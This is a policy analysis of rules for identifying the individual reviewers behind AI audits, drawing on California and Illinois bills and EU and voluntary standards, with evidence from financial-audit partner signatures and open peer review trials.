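California's AB 1405, enacted in 2026, creates a register of AI auditors instead of prescribing what they sign. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of an earlier version, from January 2027 an AI auditor would have to enrol with the state's Government Operations Agency and pay a fee before carrying out a "covered audit". ETO AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*, which reproduces the text from before the signing, shows that each auditor must file a description of itself in no more than 200 words, and its standard procedure in enough detail for a third party to judge whether its audits meet recognised industry standards.

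The register will mostly contain organisations. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the bill defines an AI auditor as "a person, partnership, or corporation" that assesses an AI system on behalf of a third party. Northfield would enrol as an organisation, and Marsh could work there for years without being listed. If she left to work for herself, she would presumably have to enrol under her own name. The register would then identify freelancers, who usually have the least money for lawyers, but not the employees of large firms.

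It also lets members of the public report misconduct by an enrolled auditor, and it requires the agency to keep each report for as long as the auditor stays enrolled, plus ten years. Later clients could learn from these reports, but each one is attached to whoever enrolled. If Marsh graded carelessly at Northfield and then moved to another firm, the complaint would stay on Northfield's record.

Another clause might preserve the grader's identity by accident. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, an auditor must keep, for at least ten years, the documents needed to show the basis of its result. Those would probably include the grading sheets, so someone who later investigated a bad audit could find out who did the grading, even though the public never knew. This is close to a sealed identity, except that the auditor holds the name rather than an independent body.

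The register covers little frontier-model auditing yet, though. It applies only to audits that a state statute requires, and SB 53 doesn't require any. METR, Apollo Research and the other auditors can therefore continue their present work for Anthropic and OpenAI in California without enrolling.

SB 813, a related Californian bill, began in 2025 as a plan for private bodies, designated by the attorney general, to certify AI models. A later version appears to have a state agency publish safety standards and auditors check companies against them. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, that version's definition of "AI auditor" adds academic institutions and non-profits to the list in AB 1405. This suits the field better, since many of the leading evaluators are non-profits, but like AB 1405, it lets an organisation be the auditor.

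### Two European rules

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is voluntary. Developers who sign it use it to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Its safety chapter asks them to have independent external evaluators test their most capable models, with exceptions, for instance if a developer has searched properly and found nobody qualified.

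The developer reports to the Commission's AI Office on each such model. The report must include any available reports from the external evaluators and explain why the developer chose them, so the AI Office will normally learn which organisation did the testing, but the report need not name the individual testers. The public may get only a summary of the developer's report, and the code requires that summary only as far as it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. However, the code requires developers to let outside evaluators keep control over the publication of their own findings. An evaluator who wants to sign can cite that clause in negotiations.

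The EU's Digital Services Act is much more specific, but it was written for another industry. Article 37 requires very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to pay for an independent audit every year. The report must name the organisation that carried out the audit, include a declaration of interests, and give an opinion that is positive, positive with comments or negative.

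The Commission's Delegated Regulation 2024/436 contains the template for this report, which includes each audit team member's personal name, affiliation, professional email address, responsibilities and work done. Of these rules, only this one would come close to linking a finding to an individual. Marsh's entry might read "wrote and graded the 40 requests", and a reader would see that nobody else had graded them.

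The platform has to publish the report, but it may remove some information, including its own confidential information and anything that would create serious security vulnerabilities. The Commission and the national regulator receive the complete text, with the reasons for each removal. The Act's grounds for removal don't obviously cover an auditor's name, but a company could argue that data protection law justifies removing it. If that argument succeeded, the regulators would still receive the names, which is a better result than Illinois may get.

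This template could one day apply to an AI company. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT's search feature in 2025, far more than the threshold. An audit would examine whether the company had met its duties under the Digital Services Act, which include assessing the risks its service poses to society. The audit wouldn't replace a technical evaluation of the model before release.

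### Voluntary standards and certificates

The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1, "Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations", is the closest thing the field has to its own standard. Its first version was last updated on 4 December 2025, according to the reference list of *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). Adan and colleagues describe it as a test of whether an evaluation had enough access, resources, freedom of analysis and openness about methods, none of which depends on who the evaluators were.

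The AI Evaluator Forum's letter of September 2026 cites METR's four-company *Frontier Risk Report* as an early adoption of AEF-1, and the report's executive summary names no individual reviewer. METR evidently thought it could follow the standard and sign as an institution, and the Forum raised no objection.

The letter sets five conditions for embedded evaluation, and none requires naming people. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and the terms they agreed to. A company could redact material for a limited time to protect certain interests, including "individual privacy". That phrase may have been meant to cover the company's staff, but an evaluator who wanted to stay unnamed could also rely on it.

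One of the letter's requests is that developers let evaluators report how their conclusions differ, both from one another and from those of the company's employees. This would give readers information they now lack, without naming anyone. In METR's study of acceleration at Anthropic, for example, a sentence such as "two of the six reviewers put the speed-up below 1.5 times" would have shown readers how far the team agreed.

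*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests several terms for the contract between developer and evaluator, including vetting the evaluator's personnel, logging what they do on the company's systems, and rotating evaluators so that they don't grow too familiar with a company they assess repeatedly. These measures require somebody to keep track of individuals, but only the developer and the evaluator need to know who they are. Outsiders would have to trust that the rotation had taken place.

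Formal certification handles names in much the same way. EVS's *New international standard sets rules for auditing AI management systems* (2025) introduces ISO/IEC 42006, a standard for bodies that certify companies' procedures for managing AI. It builds on an older standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1, which requires the certifying body to tell the client in advance who will be on the audit team and lets the client object to particular people. The audit report identifies the team but goes to the client, while the public usually sees a certificate with the certifying body's name on it. This is the worst arrangement for a reviewer who fears retaliation, because the names reach the one party with a motive to retaliate but not the public.

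Some certificates belong to individuals, like the one for AI auditing that ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, introduced in 2025. Such a certificate helps an audit's readers only if they know who did the audit, or if someone they trust confirms that the unnamed reviewer holds it.

Brundage and colleagues propose a larger system for frontier AI, with an accreditation programme that has several tiers and endorsements for particular fields. An "auditor of auditors", whose standards the government would approve, would oversee the programme and could revoke an auditor's accreditation. They model this body on the US board that oversees company auditors, which also makes accounting firms disclose the partner in charge of each audit. If the AI body accredited only firms, a careless reviewer could move to another firm. To revoke an individual's accreditation, it would need to know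 who had led each audit, though it wouldn't have to tell the public.

The table compares the rules that have reached a settled text, with the vetoed bill included because Illinois borrowed from it.

| Rule | Status | Who must be identified | Who receives the name | Is it published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Lead auditor, by signature | Developer; attorney general | Probably, as few grounds for redaction applied |
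| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Nobody, no audit required | – | – |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect January 2027 | Nobody, no audit required | – | – |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Signed July 2026; audits from January 2028 | Lead auditor, by signature, and all audit personnel | Developer; state authorities get a redacted copy | In the redacted report, unless the developer may remove it |
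| California, AB 1405 | Enacted 2026; enrolment from January 2027 | The auditor, usually an organisation | Government Operations Agency | The register is meant to be public |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary, since July 2025 | The evaluating organisation, in effect | AI Office | Not required |
| EU Digital Services Act, with Regulation 2024/436 | In force for large platforms and search engines | Organisation and every team member, with roles | Platform; regulators | Yes, unless the platform has grounds to remove it |
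| ISO/IEC 42006, with 17021-1 | Voluntary, since 2025 | The whole audit team | The client | No |
| AEF-1 | Voluntary, since 2025 | No individual, to judge by METR's practice | – | – |

### Conflicts of interest without names

Several of these rules require reviewers to disclose their interests but not their names. Under such a rule, Northfield could write "One member of the team owns shares in a competitor of the developer". Readers would know what might have biased the result, but they couldn't investigate further. If Northfield had to disclose names instead, readers could look up Ellen Marsh's publications and old job, but they wouldn't find out about her shares.

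The AI Evaluator Forum's letter says evaluators should disclose and reduce potential conflicts of interest. They should not be owned by a developer, do other significant business with one, or accept payment that depends on what they find. Brundage and colleagues want mandatory disclosure of financial interests and a cooling-off period for people who move between companies and auditors, in either direction. An organisation could make these disclosures on its staff's behalf.

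According to the California Legislature's analysis, California's AB 1405 bans an enrolled auditor from carrying out a covered audit if it has a financial interest in the company other than its fee. The ban is stricter than disclosure for the conflicts it covers, but it doesn't cover Marsh's case, because her shares are in a competitor and the enrolled auditor is Northfield, which owns none. Illinois also bans financial interests between auditor and developer, but it requires the audit report to disclose the conflicts of individual personnel as well. These would include Marsh's shares if "conflict" extends to a stake in a rival.

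A conflict rule can work without public names if someone reliable checks the declarations. Without that check, it depends on the reviewer's honesty and on how the organisation interprets "conflict", and outsiders who don't know the reviewer's name can't search for undeclared connections the way Bak-Coleman did.

Illinois is the only American state that requires frontier auditors to disclose both their personnel and their conflicts of interest. This could mislead readers if developers may redact names. Suppose an audit finds serious breaches, and its report lists Marsh, with her doctorate and twenty papers, and discloses her shares. If the developer removes the personnel list on privacy grounds but leaves the conflict statement, readers would learn that one of the company's critics has money in a competitor, but nothing about her expertise.

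## Did naming the responsible partner improve financial audits?

Illinois will make lead auditors of frontier developers sign their reports, but the first audits aren't due until 2028. Accountants have worked under similar rules for years, and researchers have compared audits from before and after the rules took effect. In Britain, audits seem to have improved once the responsible partner had to sign. In the United States, where a separate form discloses the partner's name, the most careful early study found little change attributable to the rule.

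### The engagement partner

An accounting firm that audits a company gives an opinion on whether the company's accounts present a true and fair view. The opinion is unqualified if the firm has no objection, qualified if the firm objects to part of the accounts, and adverse if the firm considers them misleading as a whole. A qualified or adverse opinion is the closest equivalent in accounting to a critical finding.

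The engagement partner leads the audit and is primarily responsible for it. In the invented Northfield example, the engagement partner would be the director who signs as lead auditor, not Ellen Marsh, who graded the answers. When auditing a multinational, the partner may direct a very large team that includes other partners.

American investors used to see only the firm's name on the audit report. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of listed companies, wanted to also give them the name of the partner responsible for the audit. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules on Improving the Transparency of Audits* (2016) gives the PCAOB's reasons. The PCAOB had observed that quality varied between audits by the same firm, and its own staff used partners' histories to help choose which audits to inspect. Shareholders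 often vote on whether to keep the auditor, but without the partner's name they couldn't look up that history.

The PCAOB also expected public naming to make partners more careful, because they would have a reputation to protect, and to make firms choose partners more carefully, because they would have to defend the choice. Some firms had chosen badly, for example by appointing a partner who lacked the necessary competence.

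Large accounting firms replied that partners already answered to internal reviews, regulators and courts. They added that a single name would make a team's work look like one person's. The PCAOB agreed that an audit is often a group effort but thought the partner's role was important enough to justify disclosing the name. It did not require firms to name the engagement quality reviewer, who checks the team's most important judgements.

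### Europe's signature and its safety exception

When an audit firm carries out a legally required audit, the European Union's *Directive 2006/43/EC* (2006) obliges at least one of the auditors who did the work to sign the report. In exceptional circumstances, member states may let the auditor withhold the signature from the public if publishing it might create "an imminent and significant threat to the personal security of any person", but the authority that oversees auditors must still know the auditor's name.

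The exception is narrow. Fear of losing work isn't a threat to personal security, and a general worry about online abuse probably wouldn't count as an imminent threat. But "any person" is broad enough to include the auditor's family and colleagues. The European Union allows a matching exception for the public register of auditors. Without it, the register could help someone work out who had signed for a firm.

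Under the European Union's consolidated text of 2026, national authorities must have the power to ban a partner from signing audit reports for up to three years. They must normally publish the name of anyone they penalise, but must withhold it if publication would be disproportionate. If firms that audit a company jointly disagree, the text requires each firm to give its own opinion in a separate paragraph and explain why it disagrees. No similar rule applies to disagreements within one firm's team.

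### Why the American name is on a separate form

According to the PCAOB's *Fact Sheet*, an advisory committee to the US Treasury recommended in 2008 that the PCAOB consider making partners sign the audit report. The PCAOB asked for comments on the idea in 2009. In 2011 it proposed instead that the report name the partner but that the firm still sign it. Accounting firms still objected, largely because they feared that partners would become personally liable.

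Their fear came from the rules for selling securities. A company that offers shares or bonds to the public files a registration statement, which includes or refers to the audit report. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue an accountant who consented to being named in the statement as having prepared or certified part of it. Section 7 requires the company to file that consent. A partner named in the audit report might have to consent each time and might then face claims over errors in the accounts. Some firms also feared more lawsuits for securities fraud, under a different law.

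The PCAOB therefore moved the name to a new document, Form AP, which the firm files with the PCAOB and which doesn't become part of the registration statement. It concluded that this should avoid the problems with sections 7 and 11. Commenters disagreed about whether the form would affect fraud suits, but the PCAOB didn't consider that risk a reason to abandon the disclosure. The PCAOB's chairman, James Doty, called the form "a middle ground approach" in a statement that Deloitte reproduces. Investor groups generally preferred a signature or a name in the audit report itself and accepted the form as second best.

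Rule 3211, which requires the form, applies to audit reports issued since 31 January 2017. The firm normally has 35 days to file after the report first appears in a document sent to the SEC, and the public can search the forms online. Each form gives the partner's full name and a ten-digit number. If the partner moves, the new firm assigns a new number but must also list the old ones, so the public can still connect a bad record to the partner. California's register of AI auditors doesn't link a reviewer's records when the reviewer changes employer.

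The PCAOB declined to copy Europe's exception for personal security. It reasoned that American companies had long disclosed the names of their financial executives and directors, and that there was no sign this had put those people in greater danger.

### How to separate the rule from everything else

Audits may improve in the year a rule starts for other reasons, such as an economic recovery or a change in another regulation. Researchers often try to isolate the rule's effect with a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group the rule affected with the change in a group it didn't.

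| Serious errors per 1,000 audits | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies whose partners the public can now identify for the first time | 50 | 40 | −10 |
| Companies whose partners the public already knew | 45 | 37 | −8 |

A simple comparison of the two years would credit the rule with ten fewer errors. But errors also fell by eight in the second group, where the rule revealed nothing new. The estimated effect is the difference between the two changes:

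(40 − 50) − (37 − 45) = −2

The comparison is valid only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the rule, though they can start from different levels. Researchers can check whether the groups changed by similar amounts in earlier years, but they can't observe what would have happened to the first group without the rule.

### What counts as a better audit

In practice, nobody can count all the serious errors, because auditors don't know which ones they missed. Researchers use indirect signs instead.

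Abnormal accruals are a common measure of audit quality. A company's profit includes accruals, which are amounts it has earned or owes but hasn't yet received or paid in cash, such as a sale on credit. Managers have some discretion over accruals and can inflate profit by, for example, assuming that every customer will pay. Researchers estimate a normal level from the company's industry, sales and equipment, and call the rest abnormal. A large abnormal amount may mean that the auditor was too lenient or that the company had an unusual year.

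A restatement, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published, is better evidence that an auditor missed something. But *What's in a Name?* (Cunningham, Li and colleagues, 2019) found that companies announced restatements an average of 786 days after the start of the misstated period. Researchers studying a rule's first year therefore have to wait before they can use restatements, and errors that nobody discovers never appear in the data.

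An increase in qualified opinions may mean that auditors have become braver, that companies' accounts have got worse, or that auditors are adding warnings to protect themselves. Similarly, higher fees may pay for a more thorough audit or just compensate the firm for a greater risk of being sued.

### Britain and the Netherlands

Britain began to require the engagement partner's signature for financial years ending in April 2009 or later. In *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature*, Carcello and Li (2013) compared British companies before and after the change. Abnormal accruals fell, fewer companies reached an earnings threshold that managers like to meet, and auditors issued more qualified reports. Audit fees rose. When Carcello and Li compared the British companies with matched companies in the United States and other European countries, the results still generally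 favoured the signature.

The effect was large. Cunningham and colleagues cite a difference-in-differences test with 2,104 observations, in which abnormal accruals in Britain fell by an extra 4.1% of a company's total assets. For comparison, American companies averaged 10.6% just before their own rule.

The rise in qualified reports is the result most relevant to critical findings, because it suggests that British partners did not become more reluctant to criticise clients once they had to sign. However, the requirement took effect during the financial crisis, when many companies' accounts were changing for other reasons. Comparisons with foreign companies help only if, without the requirement, the crisis would have affected British and foreign accounts in the same way, which is a strong assumption for 2009.

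Liu (2017), in *Does the Requirement of an Engagement Partner Signature Improve Financial Analysts' Information Environment*, found more support for the British rule. British companies attracted more financial analysts, and the analysts' forecasts became more accurate, relative to companies in France, Germany and the Netherlands, where partners had already been signing for at least two years. This suggests that the accounts became more useful, but analysts might have had other reasons to take an interest in British companies.

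The Netherlands also made it mandatory for audit partners to sign, and partners there had no tradition of signing. But Cunningham and colleagues report that researchers detected no substantial change in Dutch audit quality.

### The first year of the American rule

Cunningham and colleagues studied American companies whose auditors reported between 31 January and 29 June 2017, the first five months of the rule. The samples ranged from 2,203 to 3,226 companies, depending on the measure. They compared each company's first audit by a publicly named partner to its audit from the previous year.

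The researchers compared these companies with two other groups. For the first, they searched the websites of companies in the S&P 1500, an index of American companies, and found 167 that had already identified the partner at their annual meeting in 2016 and put a recording or transcript online. The second group was companies whose auditors had reported in the seven months before the rule began.

The table gives the study's main results. An asterisk marks a result that is statistically distinguishable from zero at the 10% level, the loosest threshold the study used.

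| Measure | Change from the year before | Change relative to companies that had already named the partner | Change relative to companies audited just before the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal accruals, as a share of assets | −0.5 points* | −0.3 points | 0.0 points |
| Risk of misstated accounts, as a score where 1 is average | −0.045* | +0.009 | +0.017 |
| Probably wrong opinions on a company's internal controls | +1.5 points* | +1.7 points | −1.9 points |
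| Audit fees, approximately | +3.8%* | +4.6%* | −0.9% |

In the first column, the rule appears to have reduced two signs of bad accounting, made opinions on internal controls slightly worse and raised fees. In the comparisons, only the rise in fees remains, and only against one of the groups. The researchers also used British companies as a third comparison group, because their audit partners had been signing for years, and found no significant effect on quality or fees.

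A result indistinguishable from zero doesn't prove that the rule had no effect. In the comparison with early disclosers, the 95% confidence interval for the change in abnormal accruals ran from a fall of 1.9% of assets to a rise of 1.4%. A modest improvement is therefore possible, but one as large as Britain's 4.1% is hard to reconcile with the data.

One of the study's nine measures of quality did improve relative to both American comparison groups. Companies became quicker to recognise bad news in their profits than good news, which accountants regard as prudent. But researchers disagree about whether the standard test for this works, and with nine measures, one may well change by chance.

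Abnormal accruals also seemed to fall more at companies with serious weaknesses in their internal controls or a high risk of being sued. This would make sense if partners worry most about being publicly named on risky audits. But the researchers ran nearly 80 such comparisons, and nine passed a 10% threshold, when about eight should by chance. The result for weak controls is the most credible, because it passed a 1% threshold against both comparison groups.

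In *Audit partner identification and characteristics*, Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash (2019) reached a more favourable conclusion about the same first year, finding higher audit quality, higher fees and quicker audits. Cunningham and colleagues point out that an earlier version of that study compared the first year with the year before, without a separate comparison group. Their own results also looked more favourable when they used this method. The disagreement therefore seems to come mostly from method, and the study with comparison groups deserves more weight.

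### Why Britain and America might differ

Chan Li co-wrote both the favourable British study and the sceptical American one, so the dispute isn't between two rival camps. The signature itself may explain the different results. A British partner signs their own name on the report that investors read, while an American partner signs it in the firm's name and is identified on Form AP, which may arrive a month later. The PCAOB argued in 2009 that signing makes people feel more responsible, and Form AP names partners without requiring them to sign in their own names.

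Another possible explanation is that American partners had less room to improve. They already faced PCAOB inspections and a greater risk of lawsuits than British partners, partly because Britain doesn't allow the American kind of class action, in which many investors sue together. If fear of inspections and lawsuits had already made partners about as careful as it could, publishing their names would add little. Cunningham and colleagues mention both explanations and say that their data can't distinguish between them.

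The Dutch result makes the first explanation less convincing. Dutch partners signed the report itself, in a legal and accounting environment similar to Britain's, yet researchers found no substantial improvement. The British result may therefore be partly due to the financial crisis or to some unidentified feature of British auditing, but there isn't yet enough evidence to tell.

### What outsiders did with the names

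CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Investors Care Who Led the Audit?* (2024) notes that early studies found no significant market reaction when Form AP filings appeared. However, Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment in which people were less willing to invest in a company if its audit partner had another client that had restated its accounts. A partner's name may therefore be of little use to investors until they can link it to the partner's record.

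Researchers have made more use of the names. Australia has required disclosure of the partner since the 1970s, which allowed a team there to study partners who earned substantial fees from networks of companies with directors in common. According to CPA Practice Advisor, such a partner had about a 3.3% chance of publicly doubting a client's ability to survive, compared with 7.3% without that dependence. The finding is a correlation, but it concerns a kind of conflict of interest that disclosing only the firm's name would hide.

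Researchers can also study traits that have no obvious bearing on competence. George Mason University (2025) describes a study of 2,829 American companies from 2016 to 2020 that sorted partners by whether their first names were common. The accounts the two groups audited differed by up to 8.3% on the researchers' measure. Some clients might choose an auditor on this basis, which would be foolish.

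Firms may respond to disclosure too. *Audit Partner Identification, Assignment, and the Labor Market for Audit Talent*, by Deng, Kim and Ye, presents a theoretical model in which publishing partners' names helps other employers identify the good ones. A firm may then assign its partners to less suitable clients to hold back their careers, even though audit quality suffers. The model predicts this, but no one has observed it. An AI evaluator that feared losing its best reviewer to OpenAI might have a similar motive.

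### What carries over to AI audits

The American rule changed less than it seems to have, because the people with the most power over a partner already knew the partner's name. The committee of directors that oversees a company's audit often interviews candidates for the job, and the PCAOB could identify partners when it inspected their work. The studies therefore measure what happened when the public learned the name too. An AI developer usually knows who its reviewers are, but in most cases no regulator does. Giving a regulator the names might improve AI audits even if publishing them added nothing, but the accounting studies don't test that.

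Audit partners are also licensed, their firms carry insurance, and a regulator can stop them from signing. Nobody licenses Marsh, so no one can take away her right to grade pathogen answers. Her signature is weaker than an accountant's because she faces fewer consequences for bad work. But signing may also change her behaviour more than it changes an accountant's. If American partners didn't improve because they already faced so much scrutiny, reviewers who face very little might improve a good deal. This is a reasonable guess, but no study has tested it.

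Accountants also work to common standards and choose from a fixed set of opinions, so an outsider can compare one partner's record with another's. AI evaluators often choose their own tests, and they complete far fewer assessments. Cunningham and colleagues started with 7,817 audit opinions from a five-month period, while METR lists 22 assessments over three and a half years. For now, a reader who looks up an AI reviewer will mostly find a career history rather than a record of past audits. It would also take many years to collect enough signed AI audits for a study like the American one.

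The studies also cover only the one senior person who answers for the whole audit, not everyone who might have to sign. At most, they support a rule that the lead auditor be named publicly. They provide no evidence on naming Marsh, or on a list of the whole team like the one Illinois will require.

The American solution to the liability problem is easier to transfer. A reviewer's name could appear in a separate public register instead of in the report, if lawyers found that this reduced the risk of a lawsuit. The register would help less against retaliation by a developer, who could search it too.

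The greatest difference between financial auditors and AI reviewers may be which mistakes they fear. Investors sue auditors who approve bad accounts, so a named partner, who has more to lose, has good reason to look harder and issue more warnings. In a theoretical model that Cunningham and colleagues cite, named partners become too cautious. An auditor can lose a client by being too strict, but courts and regulators discourage leniency. An AI reviewer has less to fear from approving a dangerous model, since the public has only weak legal claims against evaluators, and more to fear from a developer that dislikes criticism. Signing might therefore make AI reviewers more lenient, even though British accountants issued more qualified reports after they began to sign.

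## Do journal reviewers judge differently when they sign?

In several trials since the 1990s, medical journals randomly chose which reviewers had to reveal their names. No regulator has done this with audit partners, so the accounting studies had to use companies that a rule happened not to affect as their comparison group. In the journal trials, signing made little difference to the quality of reviews, but in one of them, reviewers who signed were much less likely to recommend rejection.

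Before a journal publishes a paper, an editor asks other researchers to criticise it and advise on whether to accept it. In single-blind review, which *What is open peer review?* describes as by far the most common kind, the reviewers know who wrote the paper but the authors don't know who reviewed it. In double-blind review, neither side knows who the other is. An anonymous reviewer has a sealed identity in both cases, because the editor knows who the reviewer is and can check for conflicts of interest or stop inviting somebody careless.

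*The present and future of peer review* distinguishes two practices that are both called "open" review. A journal may publish the reviews, or reviewers may sign them so that the paper's authors learn their names. Some journals do one without the other, and the public learns who criticised a paper only if a journal does both. An AI developer usually already knows who its auditors are, so the closest parallel to publishing an auditor's name is the one trial in which authors always learned the reviewer's name and the only difference was whether the public learned it too.

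### Telling the author

*Effect of open peer review on quality of reviews and on reviewers' recommendations* (van Rooyen, Godlee and colleagues, 1999) reports a trial that the BMJ, a general medical journal, ran in early 1998. The journal picked two reviewers for each of 125 papers and randomly chose one of them to be identified to the author. Two editors, who didn't know which reviewer had agreed to be identified, scored each review from 1 to 5 on points such as whether it supported its criticisms with evidence. The average scores for identified and anonymous reviewers differed by 0.03, less than the 0.4 that the researchers had decided beforehand would matter to an editor.

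Signing had a clearer effect on who agreed to review. Of the reviewers who would have to reveal their names, 35% declined, compared with 23% of the others. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from almost zero to 24 percentage points, so the true effect could be trivial or large. Only nine of the 44 who declined in the first group said their main reason was opposition to open review.

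Authors also scored the reviews of their own papers, before they knew whether the journal would accept their work. They gave an average of 2.65 to reviews that recommended rejection and 3.20 to the rest, while the editors saw hardly any difference between the two. Developers may likewise underrate audits that criticize their models, so a developer's complaint that a critical audit is poor work deserves some suspicion.

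The British Journal of Psychiatry published a similar trial in 2000. It asked all 322 of its reviewers to take part, and 245 (76%) agreed. Each time one of them reviewed a paper, the journal decided at random whether the author would learn the reviewer's name. Signed reviews scored 0.21 points higher for quality, which is probably more than chance but only about half the difference the journal had set as important. They were also slightly more courteous and took about 24 minutes longer. Reviewers recommended rejection in 18% of signed reviews, compared with 33% of unsigned ones.

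This is the most worrying result for anyone who wants AI auditors to sign, because a recommendation to reject is peer review's closest equivalent to a critical finding. Perhaps the signers were afraid to offend, or perhaps anonymous reviewers were too harsh and signing made them fairer. We can't tell which from the trial, because the scoring system doesn't measure whether a criticism is correct, a limitation van Rooyen and colleagues acknowledge in their own use of it.

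In an earlier experiment at the BMJ, researchers put deliberate errors into a paper so they could measure how well reviewers found them. The journal sent the paper to 420 reviewers, and 221 commented on it. Those assigned to reveal their names to the author were no better at finding the errors than those who stayed anonymous.

Reviewers who refused to join the psychiatry trial kept reviewing anonymously, and their 57 reviews scored lower than those of either group in the trial. So the journal might have lost little if they had stopped reviewing. But these reviewers selected themselves, and auditors who avoid signing because they fear an AI developer may be competent.

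### Telling everyone

After the BMJ made it normal practice for reviewers to sign their reviews to authors, it tested the effect of telling reviewers that their reviews might also be published. *Effect on peer review of telling reviewers that their signed reviews might be posted on the web* (van Rooyen, Delamothe and Evans, 2010) compared 471 reviews, all signed for the author. About half of the reviewers learned, after agreeing to take part, that their signed review might also appear on the journal's website. They spent 25 minutes longer on their reviews than the other reviewers did, but the quality was nearly the same, and they were not significantly more likely to recommend acceptance.

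Of the 1,039 people the BMJ approached for this study, 55% declined. That isn't strong evidence that public naming drives reviewers away, because they declined before anyone had told them whether their review might be published. Most of the first choices who said no were too busy or didn't reply, and van Rooyen and colleagues had no normal refusal rate for comparison. Some people probably refused because they disliked the idea of publicity, but we can't tell from the trial how many. If they did, the remaining reviewers were people who didn't much mind being named, and naming might have had a greater effect on everyone else.

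Another limitation of the trial matters more for critical findings: the BMJ posted reviews only of papers that it accepted. A reviewer who thought a paper was hopeless could expect the review to stay private if the editor agreed. Few of these reviewers therefore faced the prospect of publicly signing a damning verdict, which is what Ellen Marsh would do if she signed the finding that the pathogen safeguard fails.

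The table compares the three trials. In each pair of figures, the more open condition comes first, and an asterisk marks a difference that is statistically significant at the 5% level.

| | BMJ, 1999 | British Journal of Psychiatry, 2000 | BMJ, 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Author learns the name, or nobody outside the journal does | Author learns the name, or nobody outside the journal does | Public may learn the name, or only the author's side does |
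| Reviews compared | 226 | 358 | 471 |
| Quality, from 1 to 5 | 3.09 v 3.06 | 3.35 v 3.14* | 3.40 v 3.36 |
| Tone, from 1 to 5 | No separate score | 4.51 v 4.27* | No separate score |
| Recommendation | Publish: 56% v 51% | Reject: 18% v 33%* | Publish: 62% v 57% |
| Time taken | Similar | 24 minutes longer* | 25 minutes longer* |
| Refusals | 35% v 23%* | 11% refused to take part and 13% didn't reply | 55%, before reviewers knew their group |

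*Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues, 2016) combined results from trials at several medical journals. It identified seven trials of open review but left the 2010 BMJ trial out of the calculation because even that trial's comparison group had signed. Open review improved quality by 0.14 standard deviations. On the BMJ's scale, this would be about a tenth of a point, well below the 0.4 that its editors considered important. Open review had no clear effect on the time reviewers spent.

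The effect on recommendations was larger. Signing multiplied the odds that a reviewer would recommend rejection by 0.56. If 40% of anonymous reviewers would recommend rejection, about 27% of signing reviewers would. The confidence interval is wide, and in this example would run from 18% to 39%. Results also varied considerably between trials, and some trials revealed the reviewer's name only to a fellow reviewer, not to the author. The average effect is still in the same direction as in the psychiatry trial, so the leniency there was probably not due to chance. But the combined figure includes no evidence on public naming, because it excludes the only trial that tested it.

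### Reviewers who choose to sign

Most journals that allow signing leave the choice to the reviewer. *Survey on open peer review* (2017) found that 74% of respondents wanted to keep it that way, and 67% thought people would be less willing to review for a journal that revealed their identities. Of the respondents, 44% expected signing to improve reviews and 35% expected it not to. Many researchers evidently see a benefit in signing but still don't want it to be required.

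Reviewers' behaviour when they can choose whether to sign is more informative. From 2014 to 2017, five Elsevier journals (one of which had started earlier) published the reviews of every paper they accepted and asked reviewers whether they wanted to be named. *The effect of publishing peer review reports on referee behavior* (Bravo, Grimaldo and colleagues, 2019) analysed 18,525 reviews from before and during this pilot. Only 8.1% of reviewers agreed to be named, and their recommendations were noticeably more positive than those of the others.

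Publishing the reviews without names did no obvious harm. The share of invited reviewers who accepted fell from 43.6% before the pilot to 30.9% during it, but Bravo and colleagues found that the decline followed a longer trend and also occurred at five similar journals outside the pilot. They detected no significant effect on recommendations or on the time reviewers took. Reviewers seem fairly willing to have their reviews published if they can stay anonymous.

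The 8.1% who signed chose to do so after writing their reviews, so that choice can't have made the reviews more lenient. Bravo and colleagues think that reviewers who had written favorable reviews were keener to let the authors know their names.

An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose 100 reviewers finish their reports, 50 favourable and 50 critical, and then six of the favourable reviewers and two of the critical ones decide to sign. Signing hasn't changed what anyone wrote, but 75% of the signed reports are favourable, compared with 48% of the unsigned ones, when only 8% of all the reports are signed.

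If the journal then made all 100 sign, the favourable share might stay at 50%, because the same people would write the same reports. It might also rise, if the critics softened their reports or refused to review. We can't predict which from the voluntary figures, because they don't show how the 92 people who didn't want to sign would behave if they had to. The psychiatry trial only partly avoids this problem, because it randomised only reviewers who had already agreed that they might have to sign.

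Studies that favor signing need the same caution. *The academic impact of Open Science*, a review of the research, mentions that signed reviews at the publisher MDPI, where signing is optional, were on average 15% longer. Reviewers may write more when they sign, or they may prefer to sign the reviews they worked hard on. *Retrospective analysis of the quality of reports by author-suggested and non-author-suggested reviewers* avoids the problem of individual choice by comparing two whole journals, and reports that reviews at the one with signed reviews scored about 5% higher. But one journal covered infectious diseases and the other microbiology, so the difference may have nothing to do with signing.

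A more recent experiment shows that far more reviewers will sign in the right setting. *Discovery Stack Pilot demonstrates the feasibility and outcomes* describes a new review system that encouraged reviewers to reveal their names to authors and fellow reviewers, and about half did. Trainees were more willing than heads of laboratories (73% to 47%), perhaps because they wanted the recognition, though they might be expected to have more to lose. The most common reasons reviewers gave for staying anonymous were that they knew the authors or worried about professional repercussions. Named reviewers again seemed to give higher scores, in this case for a paper's impact.

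Retractions would be a better test of whether signing helps reviewers catch bad work, because a journal retracts a paper when it is found to be seriously wrong. *The ability of different peer review procedures to flag problematic publications* found no clear connection between retractions and whether anyone outside the journal knew the reviewers' names. This is weak evidence, though, since nearly all the papers in the study had gone through anonymous review.

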